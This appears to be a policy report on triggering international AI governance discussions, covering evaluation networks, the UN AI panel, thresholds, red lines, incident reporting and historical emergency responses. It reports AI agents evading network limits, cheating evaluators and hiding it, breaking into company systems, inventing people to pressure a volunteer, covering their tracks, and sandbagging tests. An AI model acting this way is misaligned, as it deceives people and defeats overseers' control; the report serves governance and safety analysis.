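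A warning from one country's testers is easier to dismiss than the same warning from several. Joint tests can show whether a worrying score comes from the model or from the way one institute ran the test, but they require common methods. The network has been working on such methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a meeting in Seoul that produced a document on best practice.

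In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) treated the change as part of a trend of removing "safety" from names. A group devoted to measurement may last longer, because governments that disagree about the danger can still agree on how to run a test. But it may also feel less obliged to raise the alarm when a result is bad.

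The most useful tests take place before release, while a company can still hold the model back. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the American government had asked for time to assess it. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it was concerned they could carry out cyberattacks.

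The US government can therefore learn about a dangerous model before anyone else outside the company. Other governments may not learn what it found, or even what it was looking for. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott et al., 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help attackers. But if the United States asked a summit to respond to such a finding, the other governments would have to take its word or run their own tests, which most of them lack the experts to do.

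### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 places drew more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. Members serve for three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The United States and China have two members each. Others come from Russia and Iran, and from countries such as Pakistan and Burkina Faso that have not endorsed any of the summit declarations. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

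The panel's members serve as individuals, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Their reports express a broad consensus, so no member has to agree with every point. The General Assembly asked for work that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. It also excluded military AI, so the panel does not cover a state's use of AI to develop biological or chemical weapons for its armed forces.

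In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. AI is also making it easier for people without expertise to develop dangerous biological agents, but the panel thought the risk of a deliberate pandemic was still poorly understood.

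At the launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," and told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). He could urge governments to act, but the panel's mandate keeps it from recommending a particular response.

The panel can also publish shorter briefs on urgent subjects. Its first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September 2026 and examined events at OpenAI between May and July. During cybersecurity training and tests, AI agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Bengio and colleagues had known of no such attack seven months earlier.

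In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Two days later, speaking for himself in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he went further, calling uncontrolled AI an "unprecedented threat" and urging governments to act now.

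The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report overlap. Bengio leads both, two other members of the panel were senior advisers on the report's 2026 edition, and the panel's preliminary report repeatedly cites that edition. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be. A government that distrusted Bengio's judgement might also discount both.

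The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The Swiss organisers could build a session around the report, though the panel wrote its reports for the UN and summit hosts don't have to discuss them.

### Reports of incidents

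The UN panel could write its brief only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed what happened and METR had investigated independently. Without such disclosure, outsiders may see no trace of an incident inside a company's own systems. The panel pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology try to record AI incidents in databases, and EU law will require companies to report serious incidents involving AI systems in high-risk uses. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government funds, counts reports of AI systems that escape their users' control, lie or ignore instructions. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

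That increase could have several causes. The agents may have behaved worse, or people may have given them twice as many tasks in July, in which case the rate of incidents did not change. Publicity might also have led more users to report problems that they would have ignored in June. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents carried out, and companies hold most of that information. Bengio and colleagues describe the same difficulty with cyberattacks, where a rise in recorded cases may partly reflect better detection.

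A detailed investigation of one serious incident can therefore be more useful than a large count of incidents. Investigators can establish what the agents did, which safeguards failed and whether anyone had told the agents to behave that way, but they cannot tell from one case how often such incidents happen. The observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, which would help establish both what happened and how often.

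### Measured capability and judged risk

A change in capability is relatively easy to measure because testers can give old and new models the same tasks and compare the results without a theory of how a catastrophe would happen. In one such test, CyberGym, AI agents try to reproduce known flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best models succeeded 22.6% of the time in 2025 and 83.1% a year later.

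Even these measurements have weaknesses. A model may have memorised the answers from its training data, or the test may become so easy that every new model gets nearly full marks. Models that recognise they are being tested can also deliberately do badly, as researchers have seen in experiments. This makes low scores less reliable than high ones as evidence of how dangerous a model is.

Any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe has to combine several judgements about things that have not happened yet. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many houses and many fires, but no AI system has ever caused human extinction, so there is no frequency to count.

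An expert can estimate the risk of loss of control by multiplying the probabilities of its three conditions. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that AI will become capable enough to escape human control within some period, a 20% chance that such an AI will tend to do so, and a 10% chance that an AI with that tendency will find the opportunity and get past every safeguard. The chance of catastrophe is then 1%. If new test results raise the first figure to 80%, the total rises to 1.6%. For a colleague who puts the second figure at 1% but agrees on the others, the same results raise the total from 0.05% to 0.08%. Both would say that the risk had risen by 60%, but the first might want an urgent meeting while the second might see little to discuss.

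A higher CyberGym score can even be a sign of greater safety, because the skill it measures helps defenders repair software as well as helping attackers break into it. With help from advanced models, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Whether the world becomes safer or more dangerous depends on who finds the flaws first and how quickly people install the repairs, which CyberGym doesn't measure.

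Experts can also disagree about whether an event has changed the risk. After the Hugging Face attack, the UN panel described the immediate lesson as a failure of basic cybersecurity, but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. Experts who stress the security failure will expect better security to solve much of the problem, while those who stress the training methods will worry that more capable agents could get around better security too.

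Under probability theory, how far such an event should change a person's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely the event was if the feared outcome is coming than if it is not. Two experts might both put the chance of an eventual loss of control at 10%, or odds of one to nine. The first thinks an attack like this was three times as likely in a world heading for loss of control as in one that is not, so her odds become three to nine, a probability of 25%. The second thinks careless security would have let the agents out in either case, so he stays at 10%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and more facts about the attack would settle their disagreement only if they showed which explanation was right.

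By the same rule, the most worried people may change their estimates the least. An expert who already gave catastrophe a high probability and had long expected incidents like this one learns little from it. He can honestly say that the risk has not risen, which a journalist could easily mistake for reassurance. A sceptic who had thought such behaviour impossible outside a laboratory should raise her estimate much more.

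An event can also reveal a risk without increasing it. The agents' tendencies came from their training and existed before anyone noticed them. The attack may have reduced the danger by exposing the problem, if companies then improved their safeguards. But governments have as much reason to act when they learn that a risk was always larger than they thought as when they learn that it has grown.

Better methods would narrow some of these disagreements. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report included forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, but only of capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, still treats the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a subject for research. Until that research succeeds, a summit host who asks whether existential risk has risen will get measurements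 of what AI can do and differing opinions about what they mean.

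## What could trigger an international discussion

Governments have not agreed at any of the four summits that a rise in AI risk should lead to a meeting. A worried government could call its allies or ask the next host to hold the summit earlier, but none of them would have to agree. The summits have no trigger (an event or finding that starts an agreed procedure), although health and nuclear agencies have had triggers for decades.

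A trigger needs a warning sign, someone whose job is to decide whether the sign has appeared, and governments that know beforehand what they will do about it. Proposals for AI triggers have mostly described the warning sign in detail and left the other two vague.

### The Seoul pledge

Ministers came closest to creating a trigger at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when they planned to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit. Their statement describes the thresholds as levels at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". The ministers also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks.

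"Absent appropriate mitigations" means that assessors would first judge a model as if it had no adequate safeguards. This is cautious, since safeguards can fail, but a company whose model crossed the threshold could reply that its safeguards were good enough. Ministers did not decide who would check. They listed factors that assessors might consider, such as a model's tendencies, its foreseeable misuses and how widely people use it, but did not say how to weigh them.

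The pledge also did not commit governments to do anything when a model crossed their thresholds. In the UK government's announcement, Michelle Donelan said that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

The pledge led mainly to research. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) approached 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should publicly report when it exceeds one. They did not agree on what else the company should do. Some also volunteered doubts about whether thresholds were a good idea, which the survey did not cover.

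The British AI Security Institute and the OECD also held an expert session at the Paris summit. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's website, the participants compared AI with aviation. American aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that prevents a safe landing. Some participants thought a similar figure would be hard to set for frontier AI, because each model is new and has many possible uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The organisers finished with a list of open questions, including what to do if a model crosses a threshold.

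Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contained thresholds. Some governments returned to the subject in November 2026, outside the summit series. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies committed to early warning systems and a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. On anything more formal, they saw value only in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration.

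### What people have proposed to watch

Proposals for AI triggers use four main kinds of warning sign.

| Warning sign | What people would observe | Who would decide | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Test results, or the computing power that went into training | Safety institutes, auditors or regulators | Audits, stronger safeguards, perhaps a pause |
| Breached red line | A prohibited behaviour, capability or use | An enforcement body that governments have yet to create | Penalties or restrictions that governments have yet to negotiate |
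| Serious incident | Actual harm, or an event that nearly caused it | The company, then the authority that receives its report | Containment, and warnings to others |
| Expert judgement | All the available evidence together | A scientific panel | A public warning, and a meeting if governments had agreed to hold one |

Each can produce false alarms or miss a real danger. Companies and governments can also hide the evidence or dispute what it means.

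### Thresholds for capability and computing power

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wanted governments at the Paris summit to adopt rough thresholds and improve them later. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* proposes starting with three of an AI's dangerous abilities: helping with biological synthesis, self-replicating, and altering and improving its own code. Governments would combine these with a limit on training computation. Where they lacked measurements, they would rely on expert consensus, as regulators do in radiology and food safety. National regulators would apply the thresholds, and the summits would revise them periodically.

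Regularly revising the thresholds would give the summit series a permanent role, but CFG did not propose that ministers should meet when a model crossed one.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with much stronger consequences. If a developer used more than a set number of floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) to train a model, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

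Under this treaty, governments would give the network authority in advance, so it could act without waiting for them to call a meeting. That would be a great advantage in an emergency. Granting this authority is also the main obstacle, since today's network works on testing methods and has no power over any company.

Computing power is convenient to monitor because advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain and officials can count them, but it is a less reliable measure of danger. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A low threshold would subject many harmless models to audits, while a high one could miss a dangerous model trained efficiently.

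Suppose training methods become three times as efficient every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take a ninth as many, about 1.1 × 10²⁴, in two years. A developer could then train an equally capable model without reaching a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Testing for dangerous abilities is more direct, but the results are harder to interpret. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, holds that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes may still not be dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for instance, is much easier than guiding a novice through making a weapon. Righetti suggests first deciding what evidence would persuade policymakers and the public to accept a pause, then designing tests to provide it. However, a failed test is now less reassuring, because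 some models recognise tests and could fail on purpose.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have also proposed a treaty, would instead make developers provide evidence that their models are safe. An unclear test result would count against the model, as it did when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. This rule would miss fewer dangers but cause more false alarms. It would not stop a company from choosing easy tests, and many experts in a survey by Schuett and colleagues worried that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or not.

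*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the clearest official proposal for linking a capability threshold to an international meeting. In this call, issued in September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not specify the capabilities, who would measure them or how quickly states would meet. The signatories include the United Arab Emirates, which will co-chair the Geneva summit, but not Switzerland, the United States or China.

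### Red lines

A red line prohibits an AI behaviour, capability or use outright, whatever safeguards are in place. When a threshold is crossed, by contrast, a company can respond by adding safeguards.

The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which three non-profit organisations launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asks governments to agree on red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The call had more than 200 signatures at its launch, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, and now has more than 300. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

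The organisers do not endorse any specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their examples include bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, on systems that deceive users into thinking they are human, and on the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Proponents of red lines argue that they are feasible because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. The United States and China have already agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This precedent is encouraging, but it was an easy case because neither government had much to gain from letting a machine decide. They would have to give up more to ban a commercially useful ability.

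Signing the call also requires little of an organisation. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed it, although the company had still published no safety framework ten months after its Seoul deadline.

The main difficulty with a ban is how to word it. A ban on all deception by AI could trigger a discussion every time a model lied in a laboratory test, while a ban limited to deception that causes a disaster would trigger one only after the disaster. A company also has more reason to hide a breach of an outright ban than a high test score, because reporting the breach means admitting to something forbidden, while reporting the score may only mean adding safeguards.

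The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, had already suggested a way to enforce red lines. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* calls on governments to register models above certain thresholds. It would also make access to global markets depend on whether a country's regulations met shared standards, so a country that tolerated dangerous development would lose trade. This could be effective against a small country, but the United States and China are such large markets that others might hesitate to exclude them.

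By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not agreed on any of the international red lines the campaign wants. On 24 November, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), António Guterres was still asking for safeguards that would arrive well after that deadline. American opposition has been a serious obstacle. Days after the campaign began, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 commits developers to being able to shut down their models but does not ban any behaviour or capability.

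### Serious incidents

An AI incident is easier to explain to a president than a test score is. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may be politically feasible only in a crisis. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the American national security think tank CNAS, described the event as a shift "from theory to reality".

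Waiting for an incident is risky because the first serious one might be catastrophic. A useful trigger would therefore have to include near misses, in which something dangerous happened but luck or a careful person prevented the harm. Near misses are more common than disasters, and people disagree more about how serious they were.

The European code of practice for AI companies already sets a scale of deadlines for reporting incidents. According to Zhang and colleagues, companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to keep quiet. But the reports go to regulators, so governments elsewhere may hear nothing unless they have an incident channel, a direct line for such warnings.

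A company can also miss an incident in its own records. Anthropic (2026) searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and announced on 30 July that it had found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. An international reporting deadline would have made little difference during those months, because such deadlines normally run from when a company notices an incident.

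Disputes are likely even when everyone accepts the basic facts. If an agent attacks a real company during a badly designed test, the developer can blame the testers, the testers can blame the model, and other governments can decide the problem is not theirs.

### China's emergency system

China already has much of the domestic machinery for an AI alarm. President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues explain that Chinese emergency law divides the work into four phases:

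1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. But Zhang and colleagues found that current rules mostly address content and ordinary security, not catastrophes. They want regulators to require safety frameworks like those in the Seoul commitments, with regular testing serving as the monitoring phase. They compare this requirement to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

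A voluntary framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI adds an earlier warning. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should strengthen protections and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on development or release. International talks could be triggered in the same way, with technical officials holding a call at the yellow line and ministers meeting at the red one. Governments would have less reason to argue over a yellow line, since it would commit them only to a call.

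Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on what happens inside China, so other governments would not learn about a dangerous model through their plan alone. The plan does make international cooperation more plausible, because Chinese officials would not have to accept an unfamiliar Western system. Its thresholds and reporting duties would resemble those already in place in Europe, California and New York.

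### The Venice proposal

Scientists at the third IDAIS meeting, in Venice in September 2024, came closer than most to designing an international procedure. They proposed emergency preparedness agreements between countries' AI safety authorities, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and former heads of state joined the later discussions.

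The authorities would convene and commit to model registration, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. These measures would work together, so the system would not have to rely on any single test or event. Authorities would learn from registration which models exist, and from incident reports when one behaves dangerously. Officials would also choose conditions beforehand, called tripwires, that would put a contingency plan into effect.

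The scientists also wanted developers to undergo independent audits and make a high-confidence case for safety before deploying any model whose capabilities exceeded a threshold. They asked for research into how states could verify claims by developers and other states. Without such research, accusing another country of crossing a tripwire might only lead to a denial.

Making safety authorities responsible has practical advantages, because technical officials can talk within hours without a summit and may understand the evidence better than their ministers. But they usually cannot promise that their governments will restrict a company, so political leaders would still have to decide on any serious response. The Venice announcement does not specify when officials should involve them.

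Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, who took part in IDAIS, said that many governments, including China's, had used its statements when making policy. However, no government has adopted the emergency agreements as the scientists described them.

### The judgement of a panel

An expert panel could raise the alarm when no single test or incident seemed serious enough, because it can consider several changes together. For example, if models became slightly better at deception, hacking and avoiding oversight over the same six months, each change might stay below its own threshold even though the combination was alarming.

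The UN scientific panel could trigger an international discussion with few changes. Its mandate prevents it from prescribing policy, but governments could agree beforehand to meet whenever it found that the evidence on severe risk had changed substantially. The panel would still report only on the science, because governments would already have made the decision to meet.

However, a panel is likely to trigger a discussion more slowly than a threshold would. The UN panel published its brief two months after OpenAI disclosed its incident. A panel that needs broad agreement may also wait until it has convinced doubtful members. It cannot assess evidence that companies or armed forces keep secret. If it warns too early, governments may ignore it the next time. Since any finding depends on judgement, a government that dislikes the conclusion can attack the choice of experts.

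### The July 2026 test

An incident at Britain's AI Security Institute shows how differently these triggers would work. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), testers gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. They left the agents' internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full abilities. They ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

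In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations without the testers' authorisation. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a volunteer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left instructions that other agents found and used.

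The volunteer refused the code. The institute's security staff noticed unusual data traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute stopped all runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

| Proposed trigger | Would the test have met it? |
|---|---|
| Computing threshold in the conditional treaty | The incident would not affect it, because training comes before such a test. If the model was already over the threshold, auditors could treat the incident as grounds for a pause |
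| CFG's capability thresholds | Probably not. The institute did not report that the agent copied itself, improved its own code or helped with biological synthesis |
| Severe risks described by ministers at Seoul | Arguably yes, since they mentioned deception and evading human oversight, but they never set a threshold |
| Red line against posing as a human | Probably, although the volunteer was not a user of the model |
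| Red line against releasing agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | No. The institute was testing the model, not releasing it |
| European deadlines for serious incidents | Doubtful, because the attack failed |
| Catastrophe as Zhang and colleagues define it | No. They have in mind at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage |
| Venice agreements | Yes for incident reporting; unclear for tripwires, which would depend on the conditions officials chose |
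| Paris Declaration of November 2026 | Very probably an "AI control incident", but governments signed the text more than three months later |

The event would not have met the triggers that depend on harm, but it would have met most of those that depend on behaviour. For existential risk, behaviour is more useful to monitor, because an agent that deceives people to reach its goal gives some warning about more capable agents, even if a careful volunteer stops it.

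There are also good reasons not to convene national leaders over this test. The institute saw a small number of events under unusually permissive conditions. Some agents had received faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible without going outside its limits, and nobody had explicitly told them to leave real people alone. At first the institute could not tell whether the agent thought the situation was fictional. However, it later replayed the scenario and reported in October 2026 that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, though newer Claude models attacked less often.

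A call between safety institutes within a few days would have been a reasonable response. They could have checked whether their own tests had produced similar behaviour and warned one another about leaving internet access on. OpenAI had disclosed its incident a week before the British discovery, and Anthropic announced its first three cases two days after. Together, these incidents gave much stronger reason to worry than any one alone, and a shared reporting system would have let people learn about all of them sooner.

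A government institute found the behaviour and chose to publish it, so concealment was less of a problem here than it might be elsewhere. A company that found the same behaviour in a private test would have had more to lose by publishing it.

### Would thresholds go out of date?

Critics often object that AI changes too quickly for any threshold to remain useful. The usual reply is to revise the thresholds often. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties to a treaty meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise them, while other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. The summits are not held often enough for either schedule, so they would have to delegate the work to a technical body.

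Some revisions would raise the threshold and others would lower it. CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations because little was then known about models above it, and recommended raising it once people considered such models safe. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can reach the same capability with less computation. Experts could therefore agree that a threshold was out of date but disagree about whether to raise or lower it, and companies would lobby for the change that suited them.

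Capability thresholds should last longer than thresholds based on computation. The ability to help a novice make a biological weapon will be just as dangerous in five years, even if developers can achieve it with a fraction of the computation. The tests will need replacing, but governments would not have to renegotiate which capabilities worry them.

### Could someone misuse an alarm?

Companies and governments can also raise an alarm to hurt competitors. A leading company might warn that models have become too dangerous just as its rivals are catching up, and a government might demand a pause that would hurt another country's industry more than its own. The temptation for a company to play down a danger to protect its product is at least as strong. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues widely agreed that conflicts of interest were a problem in setting and evaluating thresholds.

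Warnings from inside the industry are hard to interpret because the people giving them have a stake in the response. *More Than 1,200 AI Experts Call for Framework* reports that staff of several frontier companies, including the head of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support an international framework for slowing development if safety fell behind. A slowdown would restrict their own companies, but it could also preserve their lead over smaller competitors. Their warning is worth investigating because they know the technology well, but their interests are a reason to let somebody else decide how to respond.

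Outside verification is the best protection against both kinds of abuse. If testers in several countries reproduced a dangerous result, a rival could not easily dismiss it as a commercial trick. The rules could also require the party that raised the alarm to share its evidence confidentially and accept the same restrictions it wanted for others.

Even honest testers would raise many false alarms if dangerous models were rare. Suppose 10 models out of 1,000 are dangerous, and a test detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The test would flag 9 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones, so only about 15% of the alarms would be real. Halting development after every alarm would be very expensive, while a further test and a call between technical officials would cost little.

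This is a good argument for keeping the first response to a trigger small. If an alarm leads only to a call and an independent check, a company gains little by raising a false one and loses less by reporting a real one. Governments could hold a meeting of ministers or leaders only if the check confirmed the alarm. The check would have to be quick, because a dangerous model could spread or do harm while officials were still repeating the test.

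## How fast leaders met in past emergencies

The leaders of the G20 took 60 days to meet after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. In 2020 they took 56 days to meet after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency, even though they met by video call. Leaders discussed the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 much sooner, mainly because seven of them already had a meeting planned soon after it.

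The AI summit series has never held an extraordinary meeting, one called outside the regular calendar because of an emergency. The best evidence of how fast leaders can meet therefore comes from other fields.

| Emergency | Alarm | Leaders' meeting | Days from alarm to meeting | Lasting reform | Days from meeting to reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Sweden detects fallout, 28 April 1986 | G7 in Tokyo, statement of 5 May | 7 | Early notification convention, 26 September 1986 | 144 |
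| Financial crisis | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | G20 in Washington, 14–15 November | 60 | Agreement to create the Financial Stability Board, 2 April 2009 | 139 |
| COVID-19 | WHO declares an emergency, 30 January 2020 | G20 by video, 26 March | 56 | Amended health regulations, 1 June 2024 | 1,528 |

These figures depend on the date each count starts from. Banks had been in trouble since August 2007, more than a year before Lehman failed. WHO first heard of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, 86 days before the G20 call. The table counts from the point when each emergency had become hard for other governments to ignore.

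### The financial crisis of 2008

The G20 had existed since 1999, but only as a forum for finance ministers and central bank governors. On 22 October 2008 the White House announced that President George W. Bush would host the first G20 leaders' summit 23 days later in Washington.

Before the Washington summit, six central banks had already cut interest rates together on 8 October, and the leaders of the euro area had met in Paris four days later to agree on support for their banks. The summit's main contribution was a list of reforms, many with a deadline of 31 March 2009, and a promise to meet again by the end of April. At that second meeting, in London, the leaders agreed to create the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system.

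AI has no equivalent of those central banks. The AI safety institutes have no power over companies, so the response would depend much more on the politicians.

### COVID-19

WHO set up a crisis group on 1 January 2020, the day after it heard about the cases in Wuhan, according to *From outbreak to pandemic*. Its emergency committee first met on 22 January. Pharmaceutical Technology, a trade publication, reported that the members were split and decided the next day that it was too early to declare an emergency. The committee met again a week later and reached a consensus.

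When WHO declared the emergency, UN News reported just over 80 known cases and no deaths outside China. By late April there were nearly three million cases and about 205,000 deaths worldwide. The declaration came early enough to be useful, but most governments could not yet show their citizens much harm at home. WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. The G7 leaders held a video call five days later, and the G20 leaders held one ten days after that. This timing suggests that leaders responded more to the disease reaching their own countries than to WHO's emergency declaration.

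Twenty days after the G20 call, finance ministers agreed to suspend debt payments from the poorest countries, but changing the rules on health emergencies took more than four years.

### Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, staff on the morning shift at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant found radioactivity on people passing through a monitor. Jensen and Lindhe describe in *Monitoring the fallout* how Swedish researchers established that the radioactivity came from a reactor accident and not a bomb. Wind data pointed towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, and suspicion first fell on a Lithuanian plant much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl.

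The Soviet news agency TASS announced the accident that same day. According to UPI (1986), this was the first time the Soviet Union had acknowledged a nuclear accident, and Washington had apparently received no diplomatic warning.

The G7 leaders were about to hold their annual economic summit in Tokyo when the Chernobyl accident happened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Nations Vow to Raise Nuclear Issue in Tokyo* (1986), Japan, West Germany and Italy wanted nuclear safety to be a major topic, but the American secretary of state, George Shultz, did not want the accident to dominate the talks. In the G7's *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986), the leaders criticised the Soviet Union for withholding information and called for a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents "with the least possible delay".

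The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which promotes nuclear safety and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, then moved quickly. Its board held an emergency meeting on 21 May and set up a group to draft the treaty, a minister told the UK Parliament (1986). Experts from 62 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, worked in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. They agreed by consensus on two texts, covering early notification and emergency assistance, according to the IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in nuclear safety and radiological protection* (1986). The IAEA's member states adopted both on 26 September.

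The early notification convention took effect on 27 October, six months after the accident. It could take effect this quickly because only three states had to consent to be bound. If its drafters had required fifty ratifications, it might have taken years to enter into force.

According to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), the agency's director general, Hans Blix, called such speed rare but said it showed that international organisations need not be slow. Members still waived a rule requiring special sessions to open within 90 days of a request, so that they could hold this one just before their regular conference.

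The drafters saved time by using existing IAEA guidelines and by keeping the treaty narrow. The conference set aside proposals to make governments disclose accidents with nuclear weapons and report smaller accidents, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Austria's foreign minister also wanted binding safety standards that the IAEA could check. Governments agreed within five months of the Chernobyl accident to warn one another of accidents, but they did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl.

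### How a health alert works

WHO can raise an alarm without waiting for leaders to meet, under a treaty called the International Health Regulations. The procedure has five steps:

1. A government assesses an unusual health event on its territory. It asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Two positive answers are enough to require a report, and a few diseases, such as smallpox, always require one.
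2. The government notifies WHO within 24 hours of that assessment, through a national office that is always on call. This deadline appears in the amended text that the Council of the EU has circulated.
3. WHO may also act on reports from other sources. It asks the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.
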